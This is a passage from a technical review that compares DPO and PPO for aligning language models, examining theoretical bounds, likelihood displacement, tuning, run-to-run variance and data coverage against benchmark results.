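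The convergence rate for DPO does not match practice either. Each step multiplies the bound on its remaining error by $1 - \beta/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used three passes over the data at $\beta = 0.01$. Even if every pair counted as a step, those $3n$ steps would shrink the bound by only 3%. DPO models change far more than that, as the collapse on CodeContests after a single pass showed.

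### How implementation reversed a ranking

The clearest evidence for this view is an experiment in which Xu and colleagues added three techniques to PPO one at a time. The first, advantage normalization, rescales PPO's estimates of how much better each token turned out than the value model expected, so that they share a common scale. The second is a larger batch than the baseline's 64 samples. The third updates the reference policy slowly, as a moving average of the trained policy's weights.

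The table shows the reward Llama-2-7B received on HH-RLHF dialogues and the percentage of APPS programming problems Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts.

| Model | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
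| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |

On introductory problems, baseline PPO scored 16.2 points below iterative DPO, while full PPO scored 10.2 points above it. All the runs used the same model, problems and test cases for the reward, so the only quantity in the statistical bounds that arguably changed was the number of sampled responses.

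Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but on introductory problems normalization added 20.1 points and the large batch added 4.2. The moving-average reference added another 2.1 points. It also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, which changes the objective. The theorems compare methods under a fixed reference policy, but the best PPO result used a moving one.

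The three techniques explain only part of PPO's lead over DPO in dialogue. On HH-RLHF, baseline PPO already beat DPO by 0.095, and the techniques raised that lead only to 0.107. Against iterative DPO, they raised it from 0.028 to 0.040. Most of PPO's lead must have another cause, which could still be how the team trained DPO.

In a separate sweep, PPO scored 0.705 on HH-RLHF with no KL penalty, keeping most of its lead. This weakens the coverage argument, a rival explanation in which the penalty protects PPO. Clipped rewards and a short training run may have kept the policy close enough to its starting point without the penalty.

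Other teams have found PPO fragile too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no gains and sometimes made training collapse. To save time, the team also tried sampling responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64. At first this badly destabilized training, because the value model did not learn fast enough to give useful estimates. After they recomputed those estimates for each small batch, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That 0.6-point loss, from a change meant only to save time, is nearly as large as PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO.

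### How DPO training can make good answers rarer

The coverage theorems leave open whether DPO training would ever shift probability to responses that nobody compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can. In an effect the paper calls likelihood displacement, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls as the DPO loss falls. Both responses in a pair become less likely, the rejected one faster, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

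The mechanism is easiest to see with one-token answers. A language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector, $W_z$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference in log-probability between the preferred token and the rejected one is $(W_+ - W_-)^\top h$, so DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. This also changes the score of every other token, in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that direction.

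Suppose the vectors have a single dimension that measures negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and the developer prefers "No" to "Never". Training then moves $h$ in the direction $1 - 2 = -1$, toward "Yes". If $h$ moves by −2, the score of "No" falls by 2, the score of "Never" falls by 4, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. Starting probabilities of 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others become 13% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 87% for "Yes". The loss has fallen because "No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

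Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on one prompt with one-token answers, so neither conflicting examples nor long responses could be the cause. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

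For longer responses, their theory points to pairs in which the model represents both responses similarly. Let $H_+$ and $H_-$ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The similarity score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \|H_+\|^2.$$

They grouped pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512. Training lowered the probability of preferred responses more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in low-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict the effect.

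In their most serious case, they tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from the model itself, labeled refusals as better, and ran DPO. The refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals, so most pairs compared one refusal with another, like "No" against "Never".

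Neither of the statistical explanations predicts this result. The answers came from the model the team was training, so the pairs covered its typical behavior well. Fresh sampling may help in other settings, as Tang and others have tested, but it did not prevent this result. More pairs did not help either. When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, refusals rose above their original level, even though a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows would be smaller for the full dataset.

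Unlike standard DPO, PPO has a partial safeguard against this failure. If the model starts complying with unsafe requests more often, PPO samples those answers and the reward model scores them. If the scores are low, the next update makes such answers less likely.

### Whether displacement explains benchmark scores

Displacement is common but often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO improves general instruction following, where probability may move to other good answers. In math and programming, few answers are correct, so lost probability is more likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why DPO tends to degrade math and reasoning. Displacement would also fit the benchmarks, where DPO did worst on code. But Xu and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the preferred programs during training, so displacement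 is only a conjectured explanation for their result.

Researchers disagree about whether displacement is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that it is. If the preferred responses are typical of the reference policy, their average log-probability ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0,$$

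so any change to the policy lowers it. The condition matters. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0 that are equally likely under the reference policy, at $\beta = 1$. Under the best policy, the average log ratio is −0.12 over responses from the reference policy but +0.11 over the winners of comparisons between the two. A fall is therefore inevitable only if supervised training has already taught the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which is a common first step before DPO.

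Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the DPO loss. The KL penalty sums $\pi_{\text{ref}} f(t)$ over all responses, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f(t) = t\log t$. They prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset gives exactly the same DPO loss. Since $f$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, the optimum under that restricted penalty cuts every response in the data to at most 37% of its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, provided some response outside the data has at least as high a learned reward. Their alternative, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, is lowest at $t = 1$, which removes this incentive. On Reddit summaries it reduced displacement but performed about as well as DPO, so displacement may not have hurt DPO much on that task.

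Other attempts to fix displacement have had mixed results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added a supervised term to the loss, which kept the preferred responses from becoming much less likely. The model still lost ability on tasks unlike its training data, so displacement cannot be the only source of damage. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), two fixes, Cal-DPO and an added likelihood term, scored about half as high as ordinary DPO. The Cal-DPO run used the published loss unchanged. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues searched thoroughly over settings and found that Cal-DPO and DPO performed about equally on Reddit summaries, with win rates of 91.4% and 91.2%. Cal-DPO's low score in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* may therefore be due to poor tuning.

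### The starting model

DPO's results also depend heavily on the model that training starts from. On APPS, Xu and colleagues ran both methods with two versions of Code Llama 13B as the reference model. With the pretrained version, DPO solved 0.24% of problems on average and PPO solved 13.8%. With a version that had first gone through one round of supervised training on correct programs, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%, so the gap fell from 13.6 points to 2.3.

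*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using the HH-RLHF data, and reports a case where changing the starting point reversed which method did better. It measures win rates against the original instruction-tuned model. Starting from Qwen's instruction-tuned model, DPO won 46.9% of decided comparisons and direct-reward training won 72.4%. After a supervised stage, DPO won 82.0% and direct-reward training won 73.8%. The supervised stage alone reached 79.0%, so it accounts for most of DPO's gain. With Gemma, direct-reward training stayed more than 20 points ahead from either starting point. The two methods were not compared with each other, so these win rates only roughly indicate which would do better head to head.

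### Unequal tuning

PPO can go wrong in many more ways than DPO, and tuning can also improve its results in more ways. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 12 or more interacting settings for PPO and calls it the standard method that needs the most tuning. Testing every combination of two values for 12 settings would take 4,096 runs. A published PPO score therefore reflects how much tuning was done.

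Xu and colleagues gave PPO more of this effort. For DPO, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and varied only the batch size. On dialogue, they trained DPO for two passes and PPO for five, and kept PPO's best validation checkpoint. A later check at $\beta = 0.05$ and $0.2$ changed DPO's dialogue score by at most 0.014, which suggests that the choice of $\beta$ within that range did not hurt DPO much. But the pilot runs for *Unpacking DPO and PPO* favored 0.01, well below that range.

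The team tuned the two methods much more evenly in those pilots. For DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty and several batch sizes and training lengths. PPO's average lead after this search was 0.7 points. The compute was still unequal, since PPO took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors and DPO took nine hours.

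*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows how selecting the best runs can create a performance gap. The team ran PPO with a range of reward models and settings, and reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model. The best of these PPO models beat the released Tulu 3 8B DPO model, but most of the others, including those with quite accurate reward models, only matched it. Picking the best of many runs favors the method with more runs, even if the two methods are equally good on average.

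Tuning can matter just as much within the DPO family. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight direct methods the same search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, tuning $\beta$ alone raised the win rate of one method, ASFT, by 43.4 points. Many reported advantages over DPO disappeared after the search. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test PPO, but their results show that one untuned setting can cause a gap of tens of points between two preference-training methods.

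### How much scores vary between runs

Even with equal tuning, a small gap may be noise. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, with five random seeds for each, and tested them on GSM8K math problems. Standard DPO solved 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for 19 comparisons. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 6 points about one time in 20.

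Detecting a true difference of 0.7 points under the same conditions would take roughly 165 runs of each method. An average over 11 benchmarks should vary less than one small model's score on one benchmark, so the comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* would need fewer runs. Variation still seems to matter, though. On UltraFeedback, PPO scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in the batch-size experiment, which the paper describes as using the same setup. DPO scored 61.0. If the two PPO scores come from separate runs, retraining alone changed PPO's score by 0.5 points.

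## Whether the bounds predict the size and pattern of the gaps

The benchmark studies report enough about their models and data to calculate the theorems' bounds. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suits this best because it compares the two methods using the same labeled pairs and models of the same size. PPO led by 0.7 points on average. If a bound explains that lead, it should have a plausible size and rise and fall with the gap when the data or models change.

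### Benchmark numbers in the bounds

The RLHF bound of Nika and colleagues grows with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, where $d_R$ is the number of features in a linear reward and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. A reward model puts one linear layer on top of the network's last hidden vector, so the natural choice for $d_R$ is the length of that vector, which is 5,120 in the 13B version of Llama 2. Four of the five datasets had 60,908 pairs, which gives $\sqrt{5120/60908} \approx 0.29$. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so this is 29% of the range. If that range corresponded to the 100-point benchmark scale, PPO's average lead would be 0.007, about 40 times smaller than 0.29.

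The full bound is larger. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level and an unspecified constant, it is

$$\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{S_R^2\, n} + \lambda F^2}, \qquad S_R = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-2F} + e^{2F}}.$$

Here $F$ limits the length of the reward's weight vector, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the coverage number $\Lambda_R$ finite. $S_R$ is the curvature of the logistic loss at a reward difference of $2F$, the largest that the model allows. Where the curvature is low, changing the estimated reward barely changes the loss, so the labels give little information about the reward. Feature vectors in the theorem have length at most 1, so a reward can reach 1 only if $F$ is at least 1. At $F = 1$, $1/S_R$ is 9.5, and the bound is 2.8 without the coverage number. At $F = 2$, $1/S_R$ is 57.

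The coverage number $\Lambda_R$ makes the bound even larger. The difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2, so its variance, summed over all 5,120 directions, is at most 4. At least one direction therefore has a variance of 4/5,120 or less, which makes $\Lambda_R$ at least about 36 when $\lambda$ is small. A larger $\lambda$ lowers $\Lambda_R$ but adds to the term under the square root, and no choice of $\lambda$ brings the bound below 1 here.

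| What the RLHF bound includes | Value at 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ with 5,120 features | 0.29 |
| The same, times $1/S_R$ at $F = 1$ | 2.8 |
| The same, times the smallest possible $\Lambda_R$ | 99 |
| $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ alone, counting all 13 billion parameters | 462 |

Getting the third row down to 0.1 would take about 60 billion pairs.

The DPO bound does no better. Its main term, $d_P/(\beta n)$, is 8.4 at $\beta = 0.01$, the value that did best in the team's pilot runs, and the bound also multiplies this term by the coverage number. The term falls to 0.29 at $\beta = 0.29$, a temperature of the order that Nika and colleagues recommend for DPO. But at that temperature, the limit on the reward lost to the KL penalty can exceed the whole reward range. If the best response has a probability of 1% under the reference policy, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of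 4.6 from the reference, and the limit is $0.29 \times 4.6 \approx 1.3$.

### What a worst-case bound says about one dataset

With 12 times as many pairs as features, the bounds are 2.8 for RLHF and 8.4 for DPO. Because of their constants, both still exceed 1, the largest possible gap, as they do when there are fewer pairs than parameters. RLHF's smaller bound is therefore no evidence that it will do better.

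Nika and colleagues also prove lower bounds and call the result "minimax". Such a lower bound shows that some problem in the class is as hard as the upper bound allows, so nobody can prove a better guarantee for the whole class. For DPO, the proof constructs one such problem, but it doesn't show that UltraFeedback or Reddit summaries resemble it. The gap also cannot exceed 1, so a lower bound of 99 would be impossible. Either the matching bounds apply only to much larger datasets, or their hidden constants are very small.

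The error on a particular problem can also shrink much faster than a worst-case bound. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and the developer picks the one that wins more comparisons. The worse response is ahead about 27% of the time after 100 comparisons, but less than one time in a million after 10,000. A $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound shrinks only tenfold over that range because the hardest problem changes with $n$. With 10,000 comparisons, the hard case is a pair of responses whose rewards differ by about 0.01. The hardest problem for RLHF may differ from the hardest for DPO, so comparing their worst cases doesn't show which method wins on any particular problem.

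### Sparse rewards at benchmark scale

Shi and colleagues prove a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ for a reward model that exploits sparsity, against $d/n$ for DPO. With $d = 5{,}120$ features and 4.2% to 7.5% of weights measured as nonzero, $k$ is between 215 and 384. Ignoring constants, DPO then needs 1.6 to 2.8 times as many pairs as the reward model for the same guarantee.

This is one of the few predictions of a plausible size. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports DPO's score at two dataset sizes for three datasets, which lets us estimate how many pairs DPO would need to match PPO. If DPO's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of $n$, it would need 1.4 times as many pairs on HH-RLHF, 1.5 times as many on Nectar and 3.1 times as many on StackExchange. The match with the prediction may be a coincidence, because PPO's leads are between 0.1 and 0.6 points and a repeat of the PPO run on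 UltraFeedback differed by 0.5. The study also trained its reward models without the search over sets of features that the theorem needs.

At 60,908 pairs, the guarantee for the practical estimator, which uses a sparsity penalty, is 0.17 to 0.23, while DPO's upper bound is 0.08. Showing a real separation, rather than a difference between guarantees, would require DPO's lower bound, which needs $n$ of order $d^2$. For 5,120 features, that is about 26 million pairs, 430 times as many as the study used.

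### Faster rates under the KL penalty

Nika and colleagues' bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for RLHF and as $1/n$ for DPO, which suggests that DPO should overtake RLHF as the amount of data grows. Later proofs show that RLHF can also reach the $1/n$ rate when the KL penalty counts as part of the objective.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyze a procedure that matches idealized RLHF. It fits a reward to a fixed set of pairs by maximum likelihood and then returns the exact KL-penalized optimum for that reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 4 guarantees a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ on the penalized objective once

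$$n \ge \frac{6\,e^{2/\beta + 1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $C$ measures how well the pairs cover the reference policy's responses, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes twice as many pairs, whereas under a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound it takes four times as many. The proof uses the fact that the best policy for any reward between 0 and 1 gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability. Errors measured on the reference policy's responses therefore limit the errors on the learned policy's responses.

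That factor also makes the theorem useless as a forecast at ordinary temperatures. The expression in front of $C$ is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. With 60,908 pairs and perfect coverage, and ignoring the logarithm, the upper bound on the shortfall at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.3 million times the reward range. The paper's simulations use $\beta = 1$, with six possible responses and five-dimensional features, so they don't test whether performance gets that much worse at low temperatures.

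A matching limit applies to every method. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that for $\beta$ below 1/4 and $\epsilon$ below 1/256, any algorithm needs a number of pairs of at least the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\,\epsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

on some problem. The first expression is smaller when the target error $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$, and the second is smaller when it is above. The fast and slow rates therefore belong to different levels of accuracy, not to different algorithms. RLHF and DPO both face the same limit. For a linear reward, $\log N$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. With 5,120 features and $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing an error of 1/256 takes on the order of 13 million pairs, whichever method the developer uses.

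Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the fast rate, but unlike PPO with a fixed reward model, it collects new human labels on responses from a partly trained policy. Even the first batch of labels, on the reference policy's responses, has to be of order $D^2\log N/\beta^2$, where the coverage coefficient $D^2$ is about $d$ for the best possible linear design. At $\beta = 0.1$ and 5,120 features, that is about 2.6 billion pairs.

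The contrast between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ is therefore not a good reason to expect PPO to lead on small datasets and DPO on large ones. A real difference in estimation would have to come from the constants or from the classes of functions each method fits.

### Whether the gap moves with data and model size

A bound could greatly overestimate the size of the gap and still predict its pattern. If a hidden constant made every bound 10,000 times too large, the gap should still grow and shrink with $n$, the dimension and the coverage as the bounds predict.

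The five comparisons in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* offer a rough test. The four datasets cut to 60,908 pairs had the same policy, reward model size and $n$, but PPO's lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points. Under the theory, only the coverage numbers and the labels could produce this variation, and the study does not report coverage numbers. Chatbot Arena had a third as many pairs, which should raise the RLHF bound by a factor of 1.7 and the DPO bound by a factor of 3. PPO's lead there was 1.2 points, the same as on UltraFeedback, one of the four larger datasets.

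The paper also reports a difference in behavior that none of the bounds describe. On reasoning and math problems, the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this. The paper suggests that this difference may account for PPO's better reasoning scores.

The same study also varied the reward model, which allows a more direct test of the dimension $d_R$. It trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone or UltraFeedback plus five other datasets. It scored each reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. It also evaluated each one by using it to pick the best of 16 sampled responses. It then ran PPO with each reward model on the same prompts.

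| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K math after PPO | Overall score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The hidden vector of the 70B model has 8,192 entries, so $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ rises from 0.29 to 0.37. This makes the bound about a quarter worse, but the math score improved by 5 points and the overall score by 0.6. The bound also implies that more data should help, but adding the other datasets lowered the overall score by 0.6 points with the 13B reward model and by 1.0 with the 70B one, even though the 13B model's RewardBench score rose by almost 19.

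Neither result contradicts the theorem, because both violate its assumptions. The theorem takes the features as given, but a larger network computes better ones, so the benefit of the larger reward model is easier to explain as a smaller misspecification error. The mixture combines labels from different sources, so there may be no single reward that fits them all. Still, the results show that $d_R$ and $n$ are poor predictors of PPO's performance in practice.

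Shi and colleagues varied $n$ by training a DPO model and an explicit reward model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, starting from GPT-2-large fine-tuned on safety questions. They ran the experiment once with labels for which response was better overall and once with labels for which was safer, using three random seeds for each run. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

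The theory predicts this direction, and this is the cleanest evidence that the number of pairs matters. But the experiment compares two estimates of the reward and includes no PPO run, so it doesn't show how much better the resulting policy would be. The reward models were again trained in the ordinary way, which does not exploit sparsity. GPT-2-large has a hidden vector of 1,280 entries, so DPO's lower bound would apply only from about 1.6 million pairs, 180 times the size of the experiment's largest dataset. An implicit reward that relies too much on particular words would also do worst when pairs are few, which would produce the same pattern.

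### The large studies cited as support

Shi and colleagues' own experiments are small, so they list results from larger studies that they say support their theorems. Some of these results fit the theorems better than others.

Razin and others compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models, using language models much closer to current practice than GPT-2. Their results support the claim that DPO estimates rewards less accurately, but they don't show that sparsity is the reason.

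Shi and colleagues cite the success of Swamy and colleagues' small reward model in picking summaries as evidence that a policy has to be larger than a reward model to avoid misspecification. But that success doesn't show what a small policy loses. The second point from Swamy and colleagues is that online DPO adds little to standard DPO when the policy is misspecified. Yet online training lost its benefit on the tasks where producing an output should be no harder than judging one, and kept it on ordinary summaries, where the ideal policy should be harder to represent. If a limited policy stopped online DPO from helping, the pattern should be the reverse.

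The fourth item misstates the source of the reward. Shi and colleagues write that Xu and colleagues show RLHF beating DPO "with a perfect reward signal", but the table they cite contains only the SafeRLHF results, where learned models supplied both PPO's reward and the evaluation scores. Xu and colleagues call their feedback "nearly perfect" only for the programming problems in APPS, where test cases check each answer.

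The APPS results support the theorem better, but only partly. PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but it slightly lowered the 7B model's score on introductory problems, which exact optimization of the true reward should not do. If PPO led because the policy was too small to represent the optimum, its lead should shrink as the model grows, but it was largest for the 34B model.

For the fifth item, Shi and colleagues cite the results for the best recipes in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as evidence that RLHF can beat DPO with a good reward model. PPO leads in those results with both the 13B and the 70B reward models. The 13B reward model started from the same network as the policy. If the two have the same limits, the theorem predicts a tie between RLHF and standard DPO, but PPO led by 1.2 points with that reward model. If the 70B reward model is more capable than the policy and neither is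 perfect, either method could win under the theorem, so that comparison can't test it.

A weak reward model cannot fully explain why PPO did worse than DPO in the original DPO paper's sentiment experiment, because PPO also did worse there when it used the true reward.

Individually, the cited studies mostly agree with the theorems about which method performs better. This is weak support because the theorems allow every ordering under some combination of limits on the two models, and none of the studies measured those limits before comparing the methods.

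### A bound that matched an observed ranking

A bound predicted the results better in a comparison between two direct methods. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats DPO and its relatives as different choices of loss function for the same classification problem. DPO uses the logistic loss, while its variant IPO uses a squared loss that pulls the difference in log-probability ratio between the two responses toward a fixed target.

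Their theorem concerns a policy whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out other factors, its KL divergence from the ideal policy for that loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\epsilon}{c}},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover the ideal policy's responses and $c$ is the curvature of the loss near its minimum. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 when the two responses have equal implicit rewards, 0.0066 when they differ by 5, and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. As DPO training pushes the two responses apart, the loss becomes so flat that a tiny remaining error in the loss can hide a large error in the policy. The theorem therefore favors the squared loss.

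The team tested this by training T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Summary quality at first improved at a similar rate under DPO's logistic loss and the squared loss. Under DPO it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it stayed near its best level. At the end of training, the average difference in log-probability ratio was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. The measured curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss, about 3,000 times higher.

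This comparison supports a bound better than the others do, because the team measured the quantity that causes the failure according to the theorem and found it far worse in the method that failed. But the result is not a clear-cut prediction, because earlier researchers had already pointed out the logistic loss's low curvature and used it to motivate IPO. The theorem also measures each method against a different ideal policy, so a tighter bound for the squared loss doesn't by itself mean better summaries. Another prediction, that measuring probabilities relative to the reference policy helps, held consistently for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, the version without the reference policy was slightly better early in training, and the version with it did better only after both had collapsed. The team also reports tuning $\beta$ over just three values, and Gorbatovski and colleagues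 found that a wider search removed many reported advantages over DPO.

The experiment includes no PPO run, but the RLHF bound also depends on the curvature of the logistic loss. In that bound, $S_R$ is the curvature at the largest reward difference the reward model allows. A reward model trained on the same labels uses the same loss as DPO, and if its rewards stay within a few points of each other, its constant is far smaller than the 1,500 that corresponds to DPO's measured curvature. Checking this against a PPO–DPO gap would require the spread of both models' rewards and the coverage of their features. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores and training settings, but neither quantity.

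## Whether better-covering or freshly sampled data lets DPO catch up

If poor coverage causes PPO's lead, DPO should catch up once its preference pairs include responses like those its policy produces, whether the pairs are supplied all at once or gradually. If the lead depends on how training unfolds, when the pairs are supplied should matter too, because a pair's effect depends on whether the policy would currently produce its responses. Several teams have changed DPO's data while trying to hold other factors fixed, though some did so much more strictly than others.

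### Moving the starting model closer to the data

The SafeRLHF experiments by Xu and colleagues are the least controlled. Their first DPO run started from a Llama-2-7B model with supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that bears little resemblance to the safety pairs. They then trained the Alpaca-trained model further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, used the result as the new reference policy, and ran DPO again. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the dataset creators' model.

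| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, one round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
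| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Bringing the reference policy closer to the data raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Some of that gain probably came from the supervised stage itself, which trained the model on safe responses. The paper's main comparison lists a supervised model that is 52.1% safe, and if DPO started from this model, the extra supervised training added 10.5 points before DPO began. PPO also gained from the better starting model, and the difference in helpfulness between the two methods was 5.88 before the change and 6.09 after it.

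Removing data helped DPO more than matching the reference did. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the label favors the less harmful one, so DPO learns to prefer one unsafe response to another. Dropping these pairs raised both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs cannot add coverage, so this gain must have another cause.

Iterative DPO began with responses from the supervised model, and each later round used the latest DPO model as its reference. The safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round, and the separate harmfulness score kept improving until it was close to PPO's. Helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout. Later rounds had room to improve it because nearly every response was already safe, but Xu and colleagues do not explain why helpfulness did not improve.

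On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, fresh samples brought DPO closer to PPO. GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO on 100 prompts and preferred PPO on 36, iterative DPO on 28, and neither on 36. If the two models were equally good, the 64 comparisons without ties would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

### Keeping the policy close without new labels

The coverage theorems suggest a remedy that needs no new labels. If DPO fails because nothing limits how far its policy can drift from the reference policy, a KL penalty on the policy's own responses should help. The hybrid method HyPO tests this. At each step it computes the DPO loss on a batch of labeled pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and penalizes the policy for making them more likely than the reference policy does. It uses no reward model, so any improvement has to come from the limit on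 drift and not from new information about preferences.

HyPO's developers compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, training each method three times and using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

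The gain is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. The penalty also helped on general chat. DPO training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO.

HyPO still fell short of PPO on summarization. Its developers took PPO's win rate from another study with a similar setup instead of running PPO themselves, so the results don't show how much of the gap the penalty closed. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit reward, a problem no penalty would fix.

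### The same responses in a different order

A stricter test compares an online and an offline method that differ only in where their training responses come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this by using the IPO loss, the squared-loss relative of DPO, for both methods. It leaves out PPO because PPO needs samples from its own policy and has no obvious offline version. The gap it studies is therefore between two sources of responses for the same loss, with no value model or policy gradient involved.

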